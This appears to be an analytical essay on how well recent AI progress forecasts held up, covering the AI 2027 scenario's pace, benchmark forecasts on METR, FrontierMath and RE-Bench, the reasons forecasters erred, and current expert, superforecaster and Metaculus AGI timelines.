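The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains unusually specific predictions for each stage of its story. Todd cites an August 2026 update in which Lifland and colleagues, including some of the scenario's authors, estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the world would have covered 12 to 15 months of the story in the roughly 17 months since publication. If that pace continued, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and spring 2029.

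This is a good result for a forecast that many people considered extreme, but the average combines very different errors. The scenario underestimated revenue, putting the largest AI company's annual rate at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. It was much too optimistic about the length of programming tasks AI could do. A chart for the scenario, which Naam reproduces, shows AI by now doing tasks that take people months. The best model METR had measured could do tasks that take people three to four hours, at 80% success. That is less than a fortieth of a work-month.

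The grade also provides little evidence about the most important part of the scenario. The scenario's first 18 months mostly continue existing trends, while in 2027 AI takes over AI research and progress becomes far faster. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their median dates were later. The forecasters among them have since moved their dates several years later and then, in November 2026, earlier again, to 2027.

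### Forecasts that were too fast

Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies is less favorable. He finds that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Part of that gap comes from the difference between METR's clean tasks and ordinary work, which the authors had warned about.

Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were also too optimistic, though only slightly. Things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Such a delay matters little if it is never more than a year. But if events can take up to three times as long as predicted, however long the forecast, something expected in five years might take 15. We can't tell which pattern holds from the short forecasts that have come due. Amodei's January 2025 prediction of very powerful AI within two to three years is a better test, but its deadline isn't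 until January 2028.

The older forecasts that failed were mostly about machines that act in the physical world. Between 2017 and 2022, companies predicted that cars would soon drive without human supervision. Some have since given up, including Cruise, one of the leading developers. Tesla and several robotics companies also tried and failed to automate much of their factory work. These products had to work reliably around people and objects, where a high test score matters much less.

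### Why forecasters were wrong

Todd attributes many of his errors to the change of pace in 2024. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The panel seems to have gone further and forecast a return to the old trend. Growth from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours in December is one doubling every seven months, the rate before 2024, though few of the experts probably calculated it this way.

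This was a reasonable guess at first, because a short burst of progress is often followed by a return to normal. It became less reasonable as the new rate continued. If the true doubling time is four months, a forecast that assumes seven will be too low by a factor of 2.4 after one year.

Todd also blames his habit of treating percentage points as equal steps, which matters most when scores are low. The panel forecast that scores on LiveCodeBench Pro would rise from 14% to 33% in four years, which would only triple the odds of a correct answer. On FrontierMath, the odds had more than doubled in 2025 alone.

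But the S-curve explains little of the error on FrontierMath in 2026. The best score had risen from 24% to about 41% in a year. If it had kept gaining percentage points at that rate for another nine months, it would have reached 53%. If its odds had kept growing at the same rate, it would have reached 55%, which is similar because an S-curve is almost straight in the middle. The actual score was 94%. To get close, a forecaster would have had to start from the 2% score of late 2024, before o3, and treat the jump from reasoning models as part of the trend. That gives about 89%. Some of the rise may also have come from Epoch AI's revision of the test in June 2026, which fixed errors in 42% of its problems.

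Even an accurate forecast of a score can lead to the wrong conclusion about what AI can do. At the end of 2025, the best model scored above the human experts' baseline on RE-Bench, almost exactly as the AI Digest's readers had predicted. Yet AI had not automated AI research. RE-Bench has seven tidy problems with quick feedback, while AI research involves huge codebases and many tasks at once. Epoch AI's 2025 projection that models would solve SWE-bench Verified in 2026 is also hard to interpret, because the test has flaws that obscure what solving it would mean.

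In mathematics, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new results. The gap turned out to be small, presumably because a proof can often be checked in the same way whether or not anyone has found it before. So test scores were a better guide to progress in work that is easy to check than in work that is hard to check, where they overstated it. AI revenue grew faster than almost everyone expected, even though AI remained unreliable at long tasks, so customers evidently found it worth buying before it could replace a worker.

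### What the record implies for 2031

Many earlier forecasts of AI progress were too slow, but their errors are not independent, so they don't show that forecasters usually underestimate AI or that current forecasts for 2031 are too low. Most of these forecasts came from 2022 to early 2026 and missed the same few developments: the success of large language models, the arrival of reasoning models and the faster pace that followed. Forecasts that failed for the same reason should count more like one error than several.

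Almost all of the forecasts also covered only one to three years, a period in which compute, spending and staff kept growing. How well they did is therefore good evidence of how reliable forecasts for 2027 and perhaps 2028 are, but weak evidence for 2030 and 2031, when those inputs may grow more slowly.

The debate that began with *AI and Compute* is more relevant to those later years because it was about whether an input could keep growing. The critics correctly predicted that costs would rule out the steepest trend, but they could not infer from this how fast compute would grow instead. Similarly, showing now that training costs can't keep growing 3.5x a year would not establish whether compute will then grow 3x or 1.5x a year.

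We also can't simply trust the long-term views of whoever did best on the short forecasts. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree completely about how much those scores matter. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the settled questions and their views about long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

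### Current forecasts

The same groups still give widely different dates. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It set a demanding standard for AGI, which had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

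News reports often omit the condition that AGI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. The median expert put three quarters of the probability before 2065, which makes the chance 60% by then, so it would reach 50% in about 2057. Under the same forecast, the chance by 2039 is 20%.

Users of Metaculus, which combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part, expect AGI much sooner. On 26 July 2026, their median dates were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Metaculus defines both by fixed lists of tests, so an AI could meet either definition without outperforming professionals in every occupation. The AI Futures Project forecast an even earlier date, 2027, for a superhuman AI researcher.

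Forecasters disagree even when the question is the same, so different definitions explain only part of this spread. On METR's benchmark, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Eight hours is 2.4 doublings from the survey's starting point of 1.5 hours. AI would reach it in early 2027 if the length of task it can complete doubled every four months, and in September 2027 if that length doubled every seven. The experts' date therefore requires much slower growth than METR has measured over any of its main periods.

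Experts have become slightly more optimistic about AI's speed and importance. The institute asked them to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average rating rose from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06 nine months later. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement among experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

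A longer test will come in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute scores the next questions from its 2022 tournament. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.
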